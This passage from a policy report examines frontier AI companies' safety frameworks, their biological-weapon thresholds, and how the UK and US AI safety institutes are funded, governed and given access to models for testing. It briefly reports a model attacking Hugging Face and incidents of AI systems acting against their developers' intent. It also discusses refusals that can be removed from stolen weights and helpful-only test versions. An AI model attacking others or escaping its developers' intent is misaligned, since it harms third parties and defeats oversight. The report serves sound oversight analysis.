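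Some companies without a published framework may have an excuse, because the Commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that has stopped building such models has little to put in a framework. This excuse is weaker for Z.ai, since the US center considered its GLM-5.2 model important enough to assess. Z.ai has signed a separate set of Chinese industry commitments, as have DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign at Seoul. Those commitments ask companies to assess the risk of misuse in "frontier fields", but the Future of Life Institute does not count them as a substitute for a published framework.

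Publishing a framework is also a modest test. Garfinkel hoped the public could use these documents to judge companies, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined whether it could in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their team at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and address risks, and who is in charge. The scores were low, which the researchers said may be natural for a young field measured against the standards of aviation and nuclear power. More damagingly, they found that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

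The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* was milder, but also noted that frameworks often fail to connect a model's capabilities to their possible real-world effects. It cited earlier research which found that companies had kept previous voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Securing weights matters more for preventing biological misuse, because watermarks don't stop attackers and anyone who steals a capable model's weights can remove its refusals.

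### How specific the biological thresholds are

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes several ways to set the thresholds that clause II requires. Besides capability thresholds, these include risk thresholds, which put a number on the likelihood or severity of harm. For biology, companies mostly use capability thresholds and describe them in words. They use risk numbers elsewhere in their frameworks to define the harm they want to prevent.

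The Future of Life Institute compared the thresholds of five companies. Anthropic has two tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. OpenAI also has two levels, "High" and "Critical", but according to the grading sheets it doesn't clearly link its written descriptions of them to particular tests or scores. Google DeepMind has one critical level for help with such weapons and a lower one for significant but less severe harm. It also has an earlier "alert" threshold to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. When a model reaches the critical level, Google DeepMind supplements its other checks with a safety case.

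Biology can be the vaguest part of a company's framework, as it is in Meta's. For cyberattacks, Meta uses scores on test challenges to sort models into risk categories. For chemical and biological weapons, it describes three catastrophic outcomes and promises automated tests, red-teaming and human studies, but it discloses no benchmark and no score that would trigger action. The framework does call for more collaboration with trusted researchers in this area. Meta may have good reason to keep some of the detail secret. An institute could in principle see that detail confidentially under clause VII, but outsiders still could not tell whether a Meta model had crossed the threshold.

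xAI does set a number. It measures its models on an internal set of benign and restricted questions in biology and chemistry, which it developed with SecureBio, and it applies the threshold after safeguards are in place. An institute with the questions could check the result in an afternoon or so. But xAI does not tie the number to any particular threat scenario, and its framework does not explain which safeguards would change if a model failed. The result could show that the model usually refuses dangerous questions without showing how much it would help someone who got past the refusals.

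Anyone drafting a threshold can either describe the feared capability or set a test score. Two competent testers might disagree about whether a model "could substantially help a novice make a known weapon". A score on a set of questions leaves less room for dispute but may not measure the danger people fear. The note in the Seoul Commitments about being able to assess a breach favours scores, but most companies have written descriptions. An institute could reduce this gap by agreeing with a company in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold. The companies have already promised to seek input from their home governments on thresholds, "as appropriate".

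The companies also define severe harm differently. One of Anthropic's two frameworks covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI's definition requires more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count under the first two definitions but not the third. OpenAI's safeguards aren't necessarily weaker as a result, because capability thresholds determine most of what a company does. But the differences make it hard to say what the industry as a whole has promised to prevent.

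The Future of Life Institute's seven expert reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. They worked mainly from published documents and company surveys and could not verify what companies told them, such as Anthropic's report that it had fully implemented most of the policies in its framework. The reviewers also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The promise in clause I to assess risks "before deploying" may not cover that period, because the signatories never defined deployment.

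### Anthropic's revision and the promise to stop

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further revisions, up to version 3.4. Anyone checking whether Anthropic has kept its commitments first has to establish which version was in force.

Anthropic's original policy had been among the firmest in the industry. According to the 2024 forum post's summary, Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place before a model reached a threshold, or pause until it had. This was very close to clause IV, but stricter in that Anthropic had named the safeguards in advance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic moved in version 3.0 of the policy from a commitment to pause on its own towards only considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

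The policy now separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends to the whole industry. For known biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For novel weapons, it promises measures at least as strong. An institute could test both commitments. Anthropic recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers would make a strong argument that their products, or theft of their models, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That standard is much closer to the question in clause IV of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can keep its ASL-3 protections fully in place and still find that they are not enough for its latest model.

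On the ordinary meaning of the words, Anthropic's revised position falls short of the promise it made in the 2024 Seoul Commitments. Clause IV contains no exception for competition, so a company would break its promise if, because a rival was close behind, it continued to build a model whose risks it could not keep below its own threshold.

Anthropic has a defence, however, in the opening paragraph of the Commitments, where the signatories stated that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Clause IV is one of those paragraphs, so on a literal reading a company may soften even the promise to stop, as long as it does so openly. That reading is probably correct, and if so, the promise was always weaker than its publicity suggested. Michelle Donelan presented the agreement at the time as one about "thresholds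 of risk beyond which they won't release their models", and few listeners would have guessed that companies could revise the promise on their own.

There is also a serious argument for making a pause conditional. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the public may face the same models from less careful developers, and the company that stopped has less influence over what happens next. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support slowing down or pausing if others did too. But the companies have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Until they do, an institute can verify very little about a conditional promise. Its scientists can test a model and its safeguards, but they have no test for whether a competitor is close enough to justify going ahead.

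OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release if it acknowledges the change publicly, keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though companies with vaguer promises have less to retreat from and attract less criticism when they do. The same panel still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its frameworks, partly because they are more detailed than the others and provide for outside review.

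### What the governments did next

Governments also had a deadline, as ministers wanted proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the French summit in February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers at that summit stressed AI's benefits over its potential harms, which raised doubts about the future of the Seoul goals. The companies were still using three different definitions of severe harm in mid-2026, which suggests that no shared threshold came into general use. American state legislatures have come closest to setting a common number. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

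Governments did better at keeping their promises on science and institutions. They had resolved to support further editions of the international scientific report, which have continued to appear. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) described the "shared ambition" in the Statement of Intent as an agreement to launch a network of institutes, and the network launched that November. Its ten founding members differed slightly from the statement's signatories. Kenya joined although it had signed only the Ministerial Statement, while Germany and Italy, which had signed all three texts, were represented only through the European Commission.

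The Seoul texts bind governments only loosely, as Australia's case shows. Australia signed all three in May 2024 but did not open its own institute until 2026. This delay broke no promise, because the Declaration only supports efforts to create institutes. By signing the Ministerial Statement, Australia accepted that AI help with biological weapons could be a severe risk. That is a good reason to include biology in the institute's remit, but the texts leave that decision to the Australian government.

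Members of the international network of AI safety institutes can exchange evaluations or build them together. A joint test of biological misuse would fit the Seoul Statement of Intent well, but no signatory promised to take part in one. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation", which suits a body whose members agree more easily on testing methods than on which risks to test for.

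Biology is probably the hardest subject for ten governments to test together. A good set of test questions identifies the knowledge that an attacker lacks, so each member that holds a copy adds to the risk of a leak. AISI, which does not publish the details of its biology work, would presumably be cautious about sending its questions to nine partners. Members also differ in what they can contribute, since few have both a leading AI company and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Guidelines on how to run and report an evaluation are much easier to share than the questions.

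Britain and the United States have a long history of sharing secrets, so they could go further than the Seoul texts and the network. Their institutes ran joint tests in 2024 under a separate agreement that the two countries had made a month before the summit. The tests relied on trust between the two governments and on companies' willingness to hand over unreleased models, which neither government had the power to demand.

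## Legal status, remit and resources

In November 2023, the British and American governments each founded one of the two institutes that ran those joint tests. Both did so by executive decision, without legislation, and both governments have since renamed and redirected their institutes in the same way. The table compares the two with the UK AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL), a non-profit organisation with a different job, which the British government announced in October 2026.

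| | AISI | CAISSI | AIBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | UK science and technology ministry | NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce | None (independent non-profit) |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision, 2023; no statute | Executive decision, 2023, and the commerce secretary's re-establishment of it, June 2025; no statute | Government announcement, October 2026 |
| Biology in the remit | Yes, chemical and biological misuse | Yes, biosecurity and chemical weapons | The whole remit, but for detection and countermeasures |
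| Size of biology team | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Budget | Roughly $80 million a year (November 2026), with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | £100 million from the government (October 2026) |
| Power to compel companies | None | None | None stated |

The American budget is the most certain of these figures. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the same amount as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. The extra £120 million comes from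 Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. The article prints the sum in euros, but it converts AIBL's 100 million to $134 million, which matches the exchange rate for pounds, not euros.

### A ministry, a standards agency or a regulator

The AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a ministry and works close to policymakers. A 2026 job advertisement for its biology team, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, mentions "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. This access helps when a test result calls for a quick decision, but the politicians who receive AISI's findings also control its money.

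NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, so a company that would hesitate to give an unreleased model to a regulator may be more willing to give it to NIST. CAISI reports directly to NIST's director, and the commerce secretary has made the center industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

A standards agency, however, may prefer writing standards to investigating dangerous models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center should concentrate on "what NIST is really good at". MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* makes clear that he meant standards. In July, the week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, he instead spoke of "the important work of testing and evaluation" and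 agreed that the center needed more resources.

The European Union chose a regulator, the AI Office. The AI Act gives it a statutory basis and the power to require information from companies, whereas AISI and CAISI have to request it. Companies may be less candid with a regulator, since their lawyers will want to check whatever their engineers say.

Most other governments attached their institutes to existing bodies. Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University a few months later. Canada's institute is part of the industry ministry, and South Korea's is part of a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. France's institute coordinates several existing bodies under the joint direction of the national security secretariat and a directorate of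 the economy ministry. France did not create a new legal body for it. India's institute is a hub that shares out research among universities and other partners.

These arrangements are quick, cheap and well suited to work on software. They suit biology less well because an electronics institute or an IT agency has few virologists and would have to borrow them from health or defence laboratories. South Korea is unusual in having put its institute into law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute under the science minister but does not make it a regulator.

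### Biologists inside AISI

AISI employs its own biologists. Its Chem Bio team includes virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists, along with machine-learning researchers, software engineers and specialists in chemical and biological policy. The tests require this mix of skills. A virologist can judge whether a model's answer would work, a behavioural scientist can design a trial with human participants, and an engineer can get the best performance out of the model.

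The team studies how much AI can help with scientific research and with chemical and biological misuse, and whether technical safeguards reduce the danger. In an advertisement that closed in September 2026, the team said it planned to "hugely scale" its evaluations over the following year and wanted closer ties with AI companies, the biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries, and the security services.

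The successful candidate for the advertised post will choose which abilities of biological AI tools deserve attention, design experiments to measure them, and study safeguards such as access controls and monitoring. A tool that performs well on a computer can fail in the laboratory, so the job includes checking predictions against published experiments, biological datasets and expert opinion. "Where appropriate", the researcher can also work with outside wet laboratories, which handle physical samples.

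AISI therefore has biologists on its staff but relies on partners for at least some laboratory work. Britain has plenty of laboratories to draw on. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) lists more than £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, including £580 million for the Porton Down site of Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory. AISI could not build anything comparable, and a second high-security laboratory would mostly duplicate the first. Its biologists can decide which experiments are worth doing and ask a specialist laboratory to do them. However, an experiment may take longer than a company is willing to delay a release, and a defence laboratory has other urgent work.

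Hiring is also difficult. AISI offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $194,000 at the October exchange rate), outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists. At the top of the scale, nearly half the pay is a "technical allowance" added to an ordinary civil service salary. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 valued the company's researchers' time at $150 an hour or more, which comes to about $300,000 for a full working year.

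Recruits must also pass two levels of security vetting, which allows staff to see secret information about likely attackers. This access was one of the better arguments for having a public tester, but the vetting excludes some of the people who would be best at the work. The lower level normally requires five years' residence in the UK and the higher one about ten, so a German virologist who moved to London six years ago might qualify for the first but not the second.

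### The American center and its partners

CAISI has a chemistry and biology team that builds benchmarks and runs evaluations to judge what AI means for national security. The team concentrates on computational work such as predicting and designing biological molecules. A separate team works with companies to test their general-purpose models before release. None of the center's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's careers page, last updated on 30 September 2026. CAISI employs only US citizens, a stricter rule than AISI's.

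President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center seventeen tasks, from voluntary standards to the study of foreign competition, and biosecurity is only part of one of them. Divided equally, the center's $10 million would provide less than $600,000 for each task.

CAISI's remit also limits its work. It leads "unclassified evaluations", so tests that depend on classified intelligence must involve other agencies. The instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" discourages speculation, but it could make it harder to justify studying an ability that models do not yet have, and waiting until a risk is demonstrated gives governments less warning.

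The center gets much of the expertise it lacks through an interagency taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, included the defence, energy and homeland security departments, ten of the energy department's laboratories, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Members lend specialists and equipment, develop new tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The taskforce's subjects include chemical and biological security.

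TRAINS has outlasted the administration that created it in November 2024, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. It gives CAISI, a very small center, access to scientists and facilities that it could never afford. The arrangement's weakness is that the other agencies have their own priorities and chains of command. CAISI has to persuade the Department of Energy to spare virologists, while AISI can assign work to its own.

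The center's link to outside organisations is weaker. NIST's AI consortium, which had about 280 members before its relaunch in May 2026, now has a group on chemical and biological security. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes the group's job as sharing insights on new approaches to measurement and evaluation. Other groups have more specific products to deliver, such as draft standards or templates for documenting models. NIST also planned to admit technically capable organisations "on a first-come, first-served basis", which is an odd way to select participants for discussions of biological weapons. FedScoop could find no public record of the consortium's earlier meetings, goals or achievements, so it is hard to say what the new group will add.

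### What an institute without a statute risks

Biosecurity stayed in the American center's remit both times the center was renamed. But the commerce secretary made the first name change with only a statement, and could have removed biosecurity the same way.

So far, the instability has harmed the center's leadership and openness more than its biological remit. In April 2026, a new director lost the job within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Other staff have also left. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

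The center's reporting line has also become unclear. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

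Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money. They have a point, since AISI advertises its own access to the prime minister's office as an advantage. But the informality of this closeness is worrying. CAISI formally answers to NIST's director, but if someone in the White House held back a report on a dangerous model, outsiders could not tell who was responsible.

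On 24 November 2026 the center did ask for public comments, by 22 February, on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A guide to methods helps other testers, but it does not replace findings about particular models. "Uplift" in the title does not necessarily mean help with weapons, because CAISSI uses the same word for its studies of how much AI improves productivity at work.

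Congress could have set the center's duties and reporting line by statute and required it to publish. A minister would then have had to ask Congress to change these terms. A statute would not have stopped Congress from holding the budget at $10 million for three years, and directors of statutory agencies also resign.

Britain's AISI has been more stable, surviving the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024 and a change of name, and its budget is growing. But it dropped bias from its remit on a minister's instruction, and a later minister could remove biology in the same way. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make companies' testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with some legal distance from ministers. That government ended in 2026 without passing such a law.

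### The American bills

American legislators have gone further than British ones but have not yet passed a law. In February 2026 four senators, two from each party, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the center a statutory basis. The bill would require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological and radiological threats, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. It would also make it easier for the government to hire technical experts. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it went no further.

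Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led the effort in the House of Representatives. He argues that it is "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency and that the government needs one with a long-term mission. In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill of nearly 270 pages. The bill would authorise $100 million a year for the center for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

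On 25 June, the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a separate bill to make the center permanent. It authorises only $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He withdrew a second amendment as well, which would have lifted the limit on how many "critical technical experts" it may recruit. The bill would also give the center its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

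The statute would protect the center's existence better than its budget. An authorisation of $100 million would permit that spending but not guarantee it, because Congress decides separately each year how much to appropriate.

Making the center permanent would not give it power over companies either. Under the June draft, it would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress, much as it does now. A separate bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of frontier models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If both bills passed as written, these developers would be legally required to submit to private review, but government testing would still depend on their consent.

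None of the bills approved in committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), reported on 24 November that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer legislation before 3 January 2027, when a Democratic majority takes over. Bills not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. The center has supporters in both parties, so a new attempt is likely, but the wider package may not stay intact. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November and might go ahead without Obernolte.

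### A laboratory for detection and countermeasures

AISI tries to find out how much a model would help an attacker, while AIBL will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. The government's description, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer published, gives AIBL no role in testing models or their safeguards.

AIBL will also take a different form, as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. The government has yet to settle the committee's details. The government is contributing £100 million, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in credits and other support, and ministers also hope for philanthropic money. Reid sees a British pattern of setting up new AI institutions outside existing departments. AIBL takes this further than AISI, whose staff are mostly civil servants and whose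 managers need special allowances to pay them competitively. A non-profit can set its own salaries and accept donations, but ministers have less direct control over it, which could matter during an epidemic.

AIBL will also join many public bodies already working on biological threats. Fourteen British departments and agencies use the Biothreats Radar, which combines government data with public information to track outbreaks, and officials relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. The government has catalogued 49 important datasets on pathogens and plans to add more than 70. As an independent body, AIBL will presumably need agreements with the owners of such data before it can improve on their work. The plan is for AIBL to work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl, and to help the medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and for AI-designed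 drugs.

Like the screening of DNA orders, a vaccine can help whichever model an attacker used. But a vaccine comes after people have started to fall ill, and ministers cannot learn from work on countermeasures whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. The government seems to accept that it needs both countermeasures and model testing, since it announced the extra money for AISI alongside the new laboratory.

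### Misuse or accidents

AIBL's detection work covers outbreaks of any origin, but the testing institutes have narrower remits. AISI's team studies chemical and biological "misuse", and CAISSI evaluates risks to national security, including "biosecurity". Specialists usually reserve that word for deliberate threats and call the prevention of accidents "biosafety". Taken literally, neither remit covers an outbreak that a well-meaning researcher causes with a model's help.

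The UK government takes accidents seriously elsewhere. Its biological security strategy treats natural, accidental and deliberate threats together, and the 2026 progress report warns that new technology gives more people the skills for high-risk research at low cost, which it says raises the risk of both accidents and attacks. Yet the strategy's four goals for preventing biological threats cover responsible innovation, weapons, the spread of disease and border controls, and none mentions laboratory accidents by name. Accidental release is named only in a later goal, on the international response to an outbreak.

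Tests for misuse also provide some information about accidents. If a model can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work, more people will attempt work they are not trained for, including people who mean no harm. But these tests mostly count how often a model is right, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how they go wrong, which is what matters for accidents. For example, one might leave out a precaution while sounding confident.

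Safeguards are even less suited to preventing accidents. Companies design them to stop people with bad intentions, and one common approach is to vet users and give trusted scientists fuller answers. Those scientists are the most likely to have a serious accident because they work with dangerous material every day. A safeguard could pass every red-team test without making accidents among them any less likely.

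There are still good reasons to keep the remits narrow. Laboratories already have safety regulators with the power to inspect them, which no AI institute has. An attacker also tries to cause as much harm as possible, while most laboratory accidents harm nobody outside the room. A center with $10 million and seventeen tasks should be wary of taking on another.

Laboratory regulators do not receive unreleased AI models and would struggle to test them if they did. Institutes could cover much of this gap with little extra work by recording dangerous mistakes that models make in existing evaluations and reporting them to the regulators. AISI could probably do this now, because its team's remit covers AI's abilities in scientific research as well as misuse. CAISI might need permission, because accidents by well-meaning biologists are hard to classify as a national security threat.

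## How institutes get access to models and test them securely

Unlike laboratory regulators, AISI and CAISI receive unreleased AI models, but only because companies agree to supply them. Before either institute can test a new model on biology, the company has to consent, choose which version to provide, allow time for testing and explain how it protects the model. The institute also needs a secure place to run the test.

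### Asking for a model

In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The computing power used in training gives a rough idea of which systems these will be. The institute can download an open-weight model without asking once it is released, but by then attackers can too. To test any other model before release, it needs the developer's agreement.

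On 5 May 2026 the American center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover joint research and tests before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations concerned biology.

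The center's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. A spokesperson said they were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST said only that the renegotiation took account of the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies must now supply models earlier or with fewer safeguards. A memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions and isn't legally enforceable. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time or penalty for leaving.

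The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) arrangements look similar. Its list of announcements describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". AISI announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. It announced a partnership with Microsoft, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and of safeguards, on the same day as the American agreements.

These announcements identify the partners and broad subjects. But The Indian Express reported that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. So if AISI publishes nothing about a model's biological abilities, readers cannot tell whether it never received the model or tested it and kept the results private.

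A company can refuse or delay a test by Britain's AISI, or leave the arrangement, without breaking any law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel companies and relies on their goodwill. Peter Kyle's plan to make the testing agreements binding never became law. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

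Companies have reason to cooperate with AISI because its testers tell them about weaknesses they can then fix. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI's early access as "under threat". The threat comes partly from outside the companies. The US government has restricted access to some frontier AI by nationality because of fears about jailbreaks, according to SC Magazine UK. Unless such a rule exempted allied governments, it could cut off a British institute even if the developer wanted its help.

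### Which version of the model

To test a model's biological capability, an institute needs a version that will answer its questions. A company can turn off the filters around the model, supply a "helpful-only" version without trained refusals, or do both.

Suppose an institute receives only the version that customers will use and asks it 100 hard questions about biology. The model refuses 60 and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. A score of 30% is too low, because the model knows the answers to some of the questions it refused. Ignoring the refusals gives 75%, but that may also mislead, since the refused questions are probably the most dangerous ones, which the institute most needed answered. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest that testers have a better chance of telling a refusal from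 ignorance if they can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

To test safeguards, an institute needs a version of the model with the refusals, filters and account checks that users will meet. With only the helpful-only version, it could learn how useful the model would be to an attacker, but it would have to take the company's word for how hard the safeguards are to get past. Even if an institute tests both versions, the results may not apply to the model that is released. AISI has tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, and a developer could keep training a model or change its filters after such a test.

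Institutes need models with reduced or removed safeguards to test capabilities, and companies often supply them. NIST says developers "frequently" give such models to the American center, which suggests that they don't always. AISI was able to switch off the companies' filters against cyber misuse in its tests in the summer of 2026. But in 2024, Google reportedly shared a Gemini model with AISI that still had its safety training and filters in place.

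Testers also differ in how far they can look inside a model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, they can ask questions and read the answers.
- With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- With white-box access, they can examine the whole model and retrain it.

The last level is the most relevant to theft. Someone who stole the weights could retrain the model on biological data, and a tester who can only ask the model questions may underestimate what the retrained version could do.

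### Time and information

Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers' access to models before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Anthropic gave AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In a week, an institute can run question sets it prepared earlier. It doesn't have time to recruit novices, give half of them the model and compare how the two groups do over several weeks. It may also struggle to repeat a surprising result or tell whether a low score came from the model or a fault in the test. Institutes can do some of this work in advance on older models, but a new ability may need a new test.

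An executive order that President Trump signed in 2026 would allow more time for testing. It calls for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Thirty days is about 21 working days, a long evaluation by current standards. However, the order's stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, so it does not guarantee biologists the same time.

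Some institutes have also received access late, as reportedly happened after the Bletchley summit, or not at all. In April 2026 Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. The institutes in Japan, Canada and France had to rely on what AISI and Anthropic chose to tell them. Outright refusals are harder to document. A reluctant company can avoid refusing by handing over the model too late for much testing.

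Testers also need information from the company, such as its own test results and how it will deploy the model. If the company removed dangerous biology from the training data, a low score may mean that the removal worked. Testers would benefit from knowing this, because someone with the weights might be able to put the knowledge back, but AISI does not receive such training details. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between outside evaluators and AI companies. The imbalance is probably greatest in information, because testers can see a model's bad answers but may not know what the company hasn't told them.

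### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Office relies less on companies' goodwill because Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a company's documents don't show whether the company is complying with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the office's scientific panel. The office can demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets outside software send the model questions) or through other technical means, including source code. It sets the deadline, and a company that fails to provide access can be fined.

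Companies' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The duties concern models that companies place on the European market, so the AI Office probably could not demand access to a model that a company has yet to release. AISI may therefore get more access for pre-deployment testing from a cooperative company than the AI Office could get by law.

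The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, partly fills the gap. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not specify what this means in practice. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which they match to their black-box, grey-box and white-box levels of access. Under that reading, a company could call its access appropriate while letting evaluators do little more than query the model. The researchers think this might be suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, but recommend deeper access when a model's abilities have increased sharply.

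### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not intended, the companies promised much deeper access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord that contained a looser promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

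Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block what they publish and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

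Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. That choice was more awkward because the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

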